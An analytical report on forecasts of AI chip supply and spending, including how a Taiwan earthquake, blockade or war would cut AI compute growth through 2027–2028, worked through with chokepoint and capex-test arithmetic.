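Wall Street expects hyperscaler capex of $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, and the revised forecast would require well over one and a half times that. Other buyers could supply much of the difference. They accounted for 44% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the third quarter of 2026, though hyperscalers spend part of their capex on things other than AI. The revised forecast is affordable if other buyers' spending grows as fast as the hyperscalers', while the original 435 GW would require much more money than anyone currently expects to be spent. Funding could well limit the growth Europe 2031 forecasts more tightly than EUV machines do.

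According to the draft, the revised forecast was expected to appear in a scenario called AI 2030. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project released a scenario called AI 2040: Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it as the best course that governments could take and says it "isn't another prediction". The plan involves slowing AI development greatly, according to a follow-up post on further research (Larsen 2026), so any compute figures for it would be a poor guide to what happens without that intervention. The 300 GW figure therefore remains a second-hand number from a draft that does not explain how the project arrived at it, or show whether the project checked its cost or the supply of any particular input.

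### Recurring errors

Forecasters often assume that the current bottleneck will last longer than it does. Dean expected packaging and HBM to limit production until 2027, as they had when he was writing, and HBM did remain scarce. But forecasters can also make the opposite mistake. *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026), a market analyst's review of old forecasts, describes one from August 2023 that gave packaging little chance of remaining a serious bottleneck after 2024 and put CoWoS capacity at 25,000–30,000 wafers a month in 2025. Actual capacity at the end of that year was more than twice as high, yet in July 2026 TSMC still described packaging as tight enough to limit its customers' growth.

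The forecast underestimated supply, but its prediction that the shortage would end was still wrong because demand grew even faster. A forecaster who had known the true capacity in advance would probably have been even more confident that packaging would stop being a problem. Estimating when an input will run out requires forecasts of both supply and demand for each year, specific enough to separate N3 wafers from N5.

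Forecasts based on suppliers' plans can be wrong because suppliers change their plans when demand changes. Epoch AI underestimated power for AI because it relied on utilities' plans, and TSMC's packaging plans for 2025 were too low. Patel's estimate of the supply of EUV machines, which Europe 2031 relies on, may also prove too low. ASML announced its expansion for 2027 with its second-quarter results, according to Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, months after Patel made that estimate.

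Factories have long lead times, so plans for 2027 are a reasonable upper limit for that year. Plans for 2030 mostly reflect suppliers' current expectations of demand, and they can be too high. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations* reports Sam Altman's warning that several chipmakers may be counting on the same orders from OpenAI, Anthropic and a few other companies. If so, adding up the suppliers' plans would overstate how many chips customers will buy.

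A forecast that passes one check may also still fail the other. Epoch's 400 million H100e and Europe 2031's 373 GW both passed a manufacturing check before anyone asked who would pay for them. A capex test can also mislead if its budget figure is out of date. Bajarin cites a May 2024 model that projected worldwide data-centre capex of $500 billion in 2027. Anyone who tested Dean's forecast of $1 trillion for that year against this figure would have rejected it as twice what the world could spend. Bajarin now expects $1.18 trillion from seven companies alone.

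Part of that increase pays for higher prices. A public forecast from 2024 put combined 2026 revenue from ordinary memory and flash storage at $214 billion; Bajarin now estimates $550–570 billion. For semiconductors as a whole, he expects the number of chips sold to grow by only 25–30% from 2025 to 2028 while their average price nearly triples. These are his firm's projections, and a shift towards larger and more capable chips explains some of the price rise. But forecasters can't assume that the supply of chips doubles when the budget does.

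## What a shock to leading-edge fabrication would do

Every projection so far assumes that chip factories keep running. Most leading-edge factories are in Taiwan, which has frequent strong earthquakes and which China claims as its territory. A single earthquake or a conflict with China could stop much of the world's leading-edge chip production within days.

### How production could stop

The largest shock would be a war or a blockade. Bloomberg Economics modelled both in February 2026. In a blockade, it assumes that output of phones and other advanced electronics would fall by 60%, in line with the loss of Taiwanese chips. In a war between the United States and China, the fall outside China would be 75%, because fighting would also disrupt shipping and cut off factories elsewhere from Taiwanese materials and packaging. Bloomberg estimates that such a war would cost 9.6% of world GDP in its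 first year, but considers it unlikely for now.

Production could also recover faster after a blockade than after a war. A blockade could leave the factories intact, so they could restart once supplies and engineers were available, whereas missile strikes in a war could damage them. Bloomberg thinks a war might plausibly last a few months, although it models a full year for simplicity. If the factories were destroyed, the chip shortage would last much longer than the fighting.

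Earthquakes have so far caused much shorter interruptions. The earthquake of September 1999 cut the power to Taiwan's chip factories, and most of them took roughly one to two weeks to return to normal. After the magnitude-7.2 earthquake of April 2024, TSMC told investors that more than 70% of its machines were working again within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day. It scrapped some unfinished wafers, but its EUV machines were undamaged. If the 60 million H100e planned for 2027 in AI 2027 were produced evenly over the year, three days without any production would reduce output by about 0.5 million and two weeks by about 2.3 million. A closer or stronger earthquake could do far more damage, so these two cases don't set an upper limit on the loss.

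A shortage of a material could also stop production. China makes about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some kinds of chips. According to Akimitsu, China required licences for gallium exports from 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply. But the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so the ban evidently did not stop AI chip production. A near-monopoly on a material therefore does not prove that an embargo would halt production, because buyers may have stocks or other ways to get it.

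Losing the supply of new machines would have a slower effect. If ASML delivered no EUV machines in 2027, chipmakers could keep using those they already had. On the earlier estimates, the average number in use would be about 10% lower than planned in 2027 and 17% lower in 2028. Losing ASML's engineers and spare parts would be worse, because existing machines would gradually stop working too.

### Taiwan's share and the alternatives

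Estimates of Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic range from 62% to 92%. Bloomberg Economics gives the lower figure, based on capacity in 2024. The higher figure, which Akimitsu takes from research published in 2021, also appears on Vision of Humanity, the website of the Institute for Economics and Peace. New factories elsewhere probably explain part of the gap, and different definitions of "most advanced" may explain the rest.

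The 62% figure is probably too low for AI chips because it includes Samsung's and Intel's factories in the remaining supply, while TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips. The loss for AI would depend mostly on how much of TSMC's production was outside Taiwan. The calculations below use a loss of 80%, a round figure between the two estimates.

Packaging is at least as exposed, since TSMC does about 90% of it. Stratechery noted in January 2026 that chips made in Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. Losing Taiwan would therefore also hold up wafers made in Arizona, unless another company could package them.

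| Alternative | What it could supply | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | N5-class wafers, and N3 from the third quarter of 2027 | Packaging in Taiwan |
| TSMC, Kumamoto | N3 wafers from 2028 | The N3 factory is not open yet |
| Samsung, South Korea | Leading-edge wafers | Customers must redesign their chips |
| Intel, United States | Leading-edge wafers and EMIB packaging | Customers must redesign their chips |
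| Amkor | CoWoS-type packaging | Needs wafers from somewhere else |

Samsung and Intel could add little output in the first year because, according to Stratechery, adapting a chip to a new manufacturing process takes years. Tesla chips that already have a Samsung version would be an exception. Chiam and colleagues report that Samsung has also entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain.

New factories would take longer still. TSMC's chief executive says construction takes two to three years, so a factory begun in response to a shock in January 2027 would open in 2029 at the earliest. It would probably not reach full production until 2031, since that normally takes four to five years from the decision to build.

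That assumes experienced engineers are available to run it. In ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, an interview from around 2022, Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association argues that without TSMC's engineers, the rest of the world would have to relearn much of what they know and would be "a decade behind, at least". The interview's introduction suggests that production could fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years, but gives no calculation. Both estimates look somewhat too pessimistic now that TSMC runs a leading-edge factory in Arizona. Breckenfeld's main point still holds, because a war that trapped or killed the engineers would delay recovery far more than an earthquake that destroyed the same buildings.

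The supply of EUV machines would also slow recovery. By Patel's figures, chipmakers will have about 345 of them at the end of 2026. If half of those were in Taiwan and a war destroyed them, replacing them would take ASML's entire output for about two years at its planned 2027 rate, and no other chipmaker could add EUV capacity during that time.

### The arithmetic on the AI 2027 figures

Dean has the world starting 2027 with 40 million H100e and adding 60 million during the year. Suppose that 80% of leading-edge wafer production stops on 1 January and does not return that year. AI chips would keep arriving at the normal rate for a while, because factories make the logic wafers about 16 weeks before the finished chips ship and package them about 8 weeks before. If production is even through the year:

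1. The first 16 weeks bring 60 × 16/52 = 18.5 million H100e, from wafers that were finished before the shock.
2. The other 36 weeks bring 20% of normal output, or 60 × 36/52 × 0.2 = 8.3 million.
3. The year's additions are 26.8 million, and the stock ends the year at about 67 million instead of 100 million.

If 80% of packaging stops as well, only chips that are already packaged can ship at the normal rate. Eight weeks of normal output and 44 weeks at 20% add 19.4 million H100e, and the stock ends the year at about 59 million. A blockade might also trap finished chips in Taiwan, in which case additions would fall to 12 million and the stock would end the year at 52 million.

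Epoch AI estimates that additions are currently growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the same calculation gives a stock of 53 million H100e at the end of 2026 and additions of 81 million in 2027.

| Stock at the end of 2027 (million H100e) | AI 2027 figures | Current trend |
|---|---|---|
| No shock | 100 | 134 |
| 80% of wafers lost, 16 weeks of chips on the way | 67 | 89 |
| 80% of packaging lost too, 8 weeks on the way | 59 | 79 |
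| Finished chips also stuck in Taiwan | 52 | 69 |

The current trend gives much larger totals but almost the same growth. In both columns the stock would normally grow about 2.5-fold in 2027, or about 1.7-fold after a loss of wafers. An error in the starting figure therefore has little effect on the shock's estimated proportional effect.

These results are slightly too optimistic because output rises during the year. If production grew steadily at the rate implied by Dean's yearly additions, which rise from 25 million to 60 million, the first 16 weeks would bring 22% of the year's chips instead of 31%. The stock would then end 2027 at about 63 million after a loss of wafers, or 57 million if packaging stopped too.

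The chips already in data centres would keep working. Epoch AI notes that AI chips generally last several years and that retirements probably have little effect on the total. A shock to the factories would therefore not reduce the stock by much. In every case above, the world ends 2027 with more AI compute than it had at the start.

#### The second year

The damage is greater in 2028, when all the chips that were on the way before the shock have arrived. If the surviving factories repeated their reduced output of 12 million H100e, the stock would grow from 67 million to 79 million, or 18%. Without the shock, the stock would reach about 200 million, assuming chip production grows 1.25-fold after 2027, as Dean expects, and chip efficiency keeps improving 1.35-fold.

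Retirements also matter more when few new chips arrive. By Dean's figures, the world had about 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024. If all of those chips wore out in 2028, the loss would cancel more than two-thirds of that year's additions. But because replacements would be scarce, owners would have a strong reason to keep their chips running longer.

#### Other sizes and durations

For a shock on 1 January, the general formula is:

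compute added = planned additions × (1 − s × w ÷ 52)

s is the share of production lost, and w is the number of weeks in the year when fewer finished chips arrive. If 16 weeks of chips are already on the way, w equals the length of the stoppage in weeks, up to a maximum of 36. The table applies the formula to the AI 2027 figures, using the high and low estimates of Taiwan's share as well as 80%.

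| Length of stoppage | Stock if 62% is lost | Stock if 80% is lost | Stock if 92% is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 99 million | 98 million | 98 million |
| 8 weeks | 94 million | 93 million | 92 million |
| 26 weeks | 81 million | 76 million | 72 million |
| Rest of the year | 74 million | 67 million | 62 million |

The length of a stoppage matters more than the exact share of production it affects. Halting 92% of production for two months does less harm by the end of the year than halting 62% for six. A forecaster's effort is therefore better spent estimating how long factories would be closed than choosing between the published figures for Taiwan's share. The formula assumes that factories return to full output at once, so a slow restart should count as part of the stoppage.

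The effect also depends on when the shock happens. If wafer production stopped in mid-September, almost all of the chips due in 2027 would still arrive, and the stock would end the year close to 100 million H100e. The loss would appear in 2028, so the total at the end of 2027 would not show it.

A leading AI company could partly protect itself by taking a larger share of the chips. In Dean's forecast, the leading company's share of the world's compute grows 1.5-fold a year. If that continued while the world's stock grew 1.67-fold, the company's compute would still grow 2.5-fold in 2027, compared with 3.75-fold without the shock. The company would be taking share from other users, who might bid harder for chips in a shortage.

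### Running the shock through chokepoint analysis

The calculation so far assumes that AI chips lose the same share of output as everything else. But AI companies could take wafers that phone and PC makers would otherwise have bought. If AI chips normally use a share a of an input and the world loses a share s of it, the most AI chip production that could continue is:

share of normal AI output = (1 − s) ÷ a, up to 100%

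For example, if AI uses 12% of leading-edge wafers and the total supply falls by 80%, the remaining 20% is more than enough for AI if all other users give up their wafers. The table applies the formula to Epoch AI's estimate of AI's share for 2025 and Chiam and colleagues' estimates for 2026 and 2027, with "just under 60%" rounded to 60% and "over 90%" to 90%.

| Input | AI's share | Largest loss AI could absorb | AI output left after a 62% loss | AI output left after an 80% loss |
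|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers, 2025 | 12% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| N3 wafers, 2026 | 60% | 40% | 63% | 33% |
| N3 wafers, 2027 | 86% | 14% | 44% | 23% |
| CoWoS packaging, 2025 | 90% | 10% | 42% | 22% |

Phone and PC wafers therefore protected AI against a wafer shock in 2025, but they no longer can because AI has already taken most of them. In 2027, diverting every surviving N3 wafer to AI would raise the year-end stock in the AI 2027 example only from 67 million to 68 million H100e.

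The 2025 figures overstate the protection somewhat, partly because they combine N5 and N3 wafers. More importantly, the formula assumes that the surviving wafers could carry AI designs. That is reasonable if an earthquake closes some of TSMC's factories and spares others, but less so if all of Taiwan is lost, because much of the surviving capacity would belong to Samsung and Intel. Partly processed phone wafers also could not become AI chips, so output might still dip for a few months before the diverted wafers arrived.

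AI companies could have taken almost no packaging capacity from other customers, even in 2025. But a stoppage that affected only packaging would do less permanent damage, because TSMC could keep making wafers and store them, as it did in 2023 when packaging capacity was short, and package them later.

After a complete stop of 26 weeks, lines with 15% spare capacity would still need 173 weeks, more than three years, to clear the backlog. New packaging lines would shorten this greatly.

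After a loss of logic wafers, memory would stop being scarce for AI chips. If AI chip output fell by 80%, AI chips would need about a fifth as much HBM, and memory makers in South Korea would have far more than they could sell to AI customers. A war over Taiwan could change that. Bloomberg Economics expects one to disrupt South Korean ports and cut South Korea's GDP by 23%, so a shock in Taiwan could also reduce the supply of inputs made elsewhere.

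### Running it through the capex test

Making the chips is a small part of what AI infrastructure costs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates that the four largest AI chip designers spent about $53 billion on components in 2025, including logic dies, memory and packaging. That is roughly 13% of the $400 billion that Dean projected for AI data centres that year. If the components were unavailable, most of what the other 87% buys would sit idle.

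A capex test that uses the old unit cost cannot detect a shock to leading-edge fabrication. Before the shock, 60 million H100e at $15,000 each cost $900 billion. After it, the calculated cost is the same and buyers may still have the money, so the projection passes even though factories can deliver fewer than half the chips.

Repairing the test takes four steps:

1. Use chokepoint analysis to find how much compute the factories can still deliver.
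2. Subtract the cost of replacement factories from the budget, if the buyers have to pay for them.
3. Divide the remaining money by the compute available. This gives the price at which the buyers would spend everything they have.
4. Multiply the original projection by that price and compare the result with the budget.

A gigawatt of Rubin chips provides about 2 million H100e, so 60 million H100e a year is 30 GW, of which the shock removes 24 GW. If logic factories cost $2.5 billion per gigawatt of yearly output, as estimated earlier, replacing the lost capacity would cost roughly $60 billion, or $20 billion a year over three years. This estimate leaves out packaging lines and any extra cost of building quickly.

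| | Old test | Wafers lost | Wafers and packaging lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute available in 2027 (million H100e) | 60 | 26.8 | 19.4 |
| Replacement factories, first year | none | $20bn | $20bn |
| Money left for chips and servers | $900bn | $880bn | $880bn |
| Price per H100e | $15,000 | $32,800 | $45,400 |
| Cost of the original 60 million | $0.9tn | $2.0tn | $2.7tn |

At the new prices, the original projection costs two to three times the budget, so it correctly fails the capex test. The replacement factories barely affect the result. Even if they cost five times as much, they would take $100 billion a year from a budget of $900 billion, so a lack of money would not delay them. ChinaTalk's estimate of trillions of dollars is for the much larger task of replacing Taiwan's chip industry, including production of older kinds of chips for cars and appliances.

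#### How far prices would rise

The prices in the table assume that buyers spend their whole budget however much chips cost. In practice, some would cancel projects as chips became more expensive. The table below shows how much this matters when only wafers are lost, and it excludes the small cost of new factories.

| Fall in demand when the price rises by 1% | Price per H100e | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
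| 0.5% | $75,000 | $2.0tn |
| 1% | $33,600 | $900bn |
| 2% | $22,500 | $600bn |

Buyers are likely to have well under $2 trillion to spend in 2027, so prices would probably not stay near $75,000. The other two cases are plausible, and in both, the compute added that year would fall by 55%. Capex would be a poor indicator of the damage because it would stay level in one case and fall by a third in the other.

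The 2026 chip market is a milder example. Cyprus Mail's *AI bottlenecks set to continue until 2027, Omdia says* (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia expects worldwide chip revenue to rise by 94% that year, mainly because of memory. New factories take two or more years to build, so manufacturers cannot double their output in one year, and much of the increase must come from higher prices and more expensive products.

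Most of the scarcity price would go to companies that already had chips. Replacing the 40 million H100e in existence at the start of 2027 would cost $600 billion at $15,000 each, or $1.3 trillion at $33,600 each. Cloud companies could charge much higher rent for them, which would make it harder for AI companies that rent their compute to keep growing but would not lead to more chips being made in 2027.

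#### Whether the money would remain

Most buyers would probably still have their money after an earthquake, but a war could leave them with less. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would reduce US GDP by 6.6% in the first year, and adds that a stock-market crash and a fall in AI investment could make the loss larger. TSMC's ten largest customers have a combined market value of $14 trillion. Hyperscalers that rely on selling shares and bonds to cover the gap between capex and cash flow could lose that funding just as chip prices rose.

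Even so, chips would probably remain scarcer than money for the first year. At the old unit cost, the 26.8 million H100e still available would cost about $400 billion, so buyers could afford them all even if budgets fell from $900 billion to $450 billion. If budgets fell below about $400 billion, money would limit purchases and prices would not rise, but fewer companies would be willing to pay for replacement factories, so the recovery would take longer.

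### An unexpected gain in capacity

The opposite shock is an unplanned increase in available fabrication capacity, for example because phone sales collapse or a factory opens early. In 2025, extra logic wafers would have made little difference, because packaging and memory were the tighter limits.

In 2026, extra N3 wafers would be more useful, but only until memory ran out. Figures from Chiam and colleagues allow a rough estimate of when that would happen. A 25% fall in consumer devices would free 27.7 billion gigabits of memory. That is nearly 80% of HBM demand, so total HBM demand is about 35 billion gigabits.

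A Rubin chip has 288 GB of memory (about 2,300 gigabits), 50% more than a B200. If memory makers could supply 10% more HBM, the extra would be enough for about 1.5 million Rubins, or 1.2 million if one package in five failed. Those chips would need 190,000–240,000 wafers at the rate Chiam and colleagues give, which is 109,000 wafers for 0.7 million Rubins. Total N3 output is at least a million wafers a year, so an unexpected gain of roughly a fifth would use up the extra memory. Further wafers would add no Rubins until HBM supply grew or Nvidia put less of it on each chip.

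A gain in capacity creates the opposite error in the capex test. If factories could deliver 120 million H100e in 2027, they would cost $1.8 trillion at $15,000 each, and the projection would look unaffordable. But prices would probably fall, since Nvidia has wide profit margins and would have to compete harder for customers once chips were plentiful. At $9,000 per H100e, the same chips would cost $1.1 trillion, close to what analysts already expect hyperscalers to spend that year.
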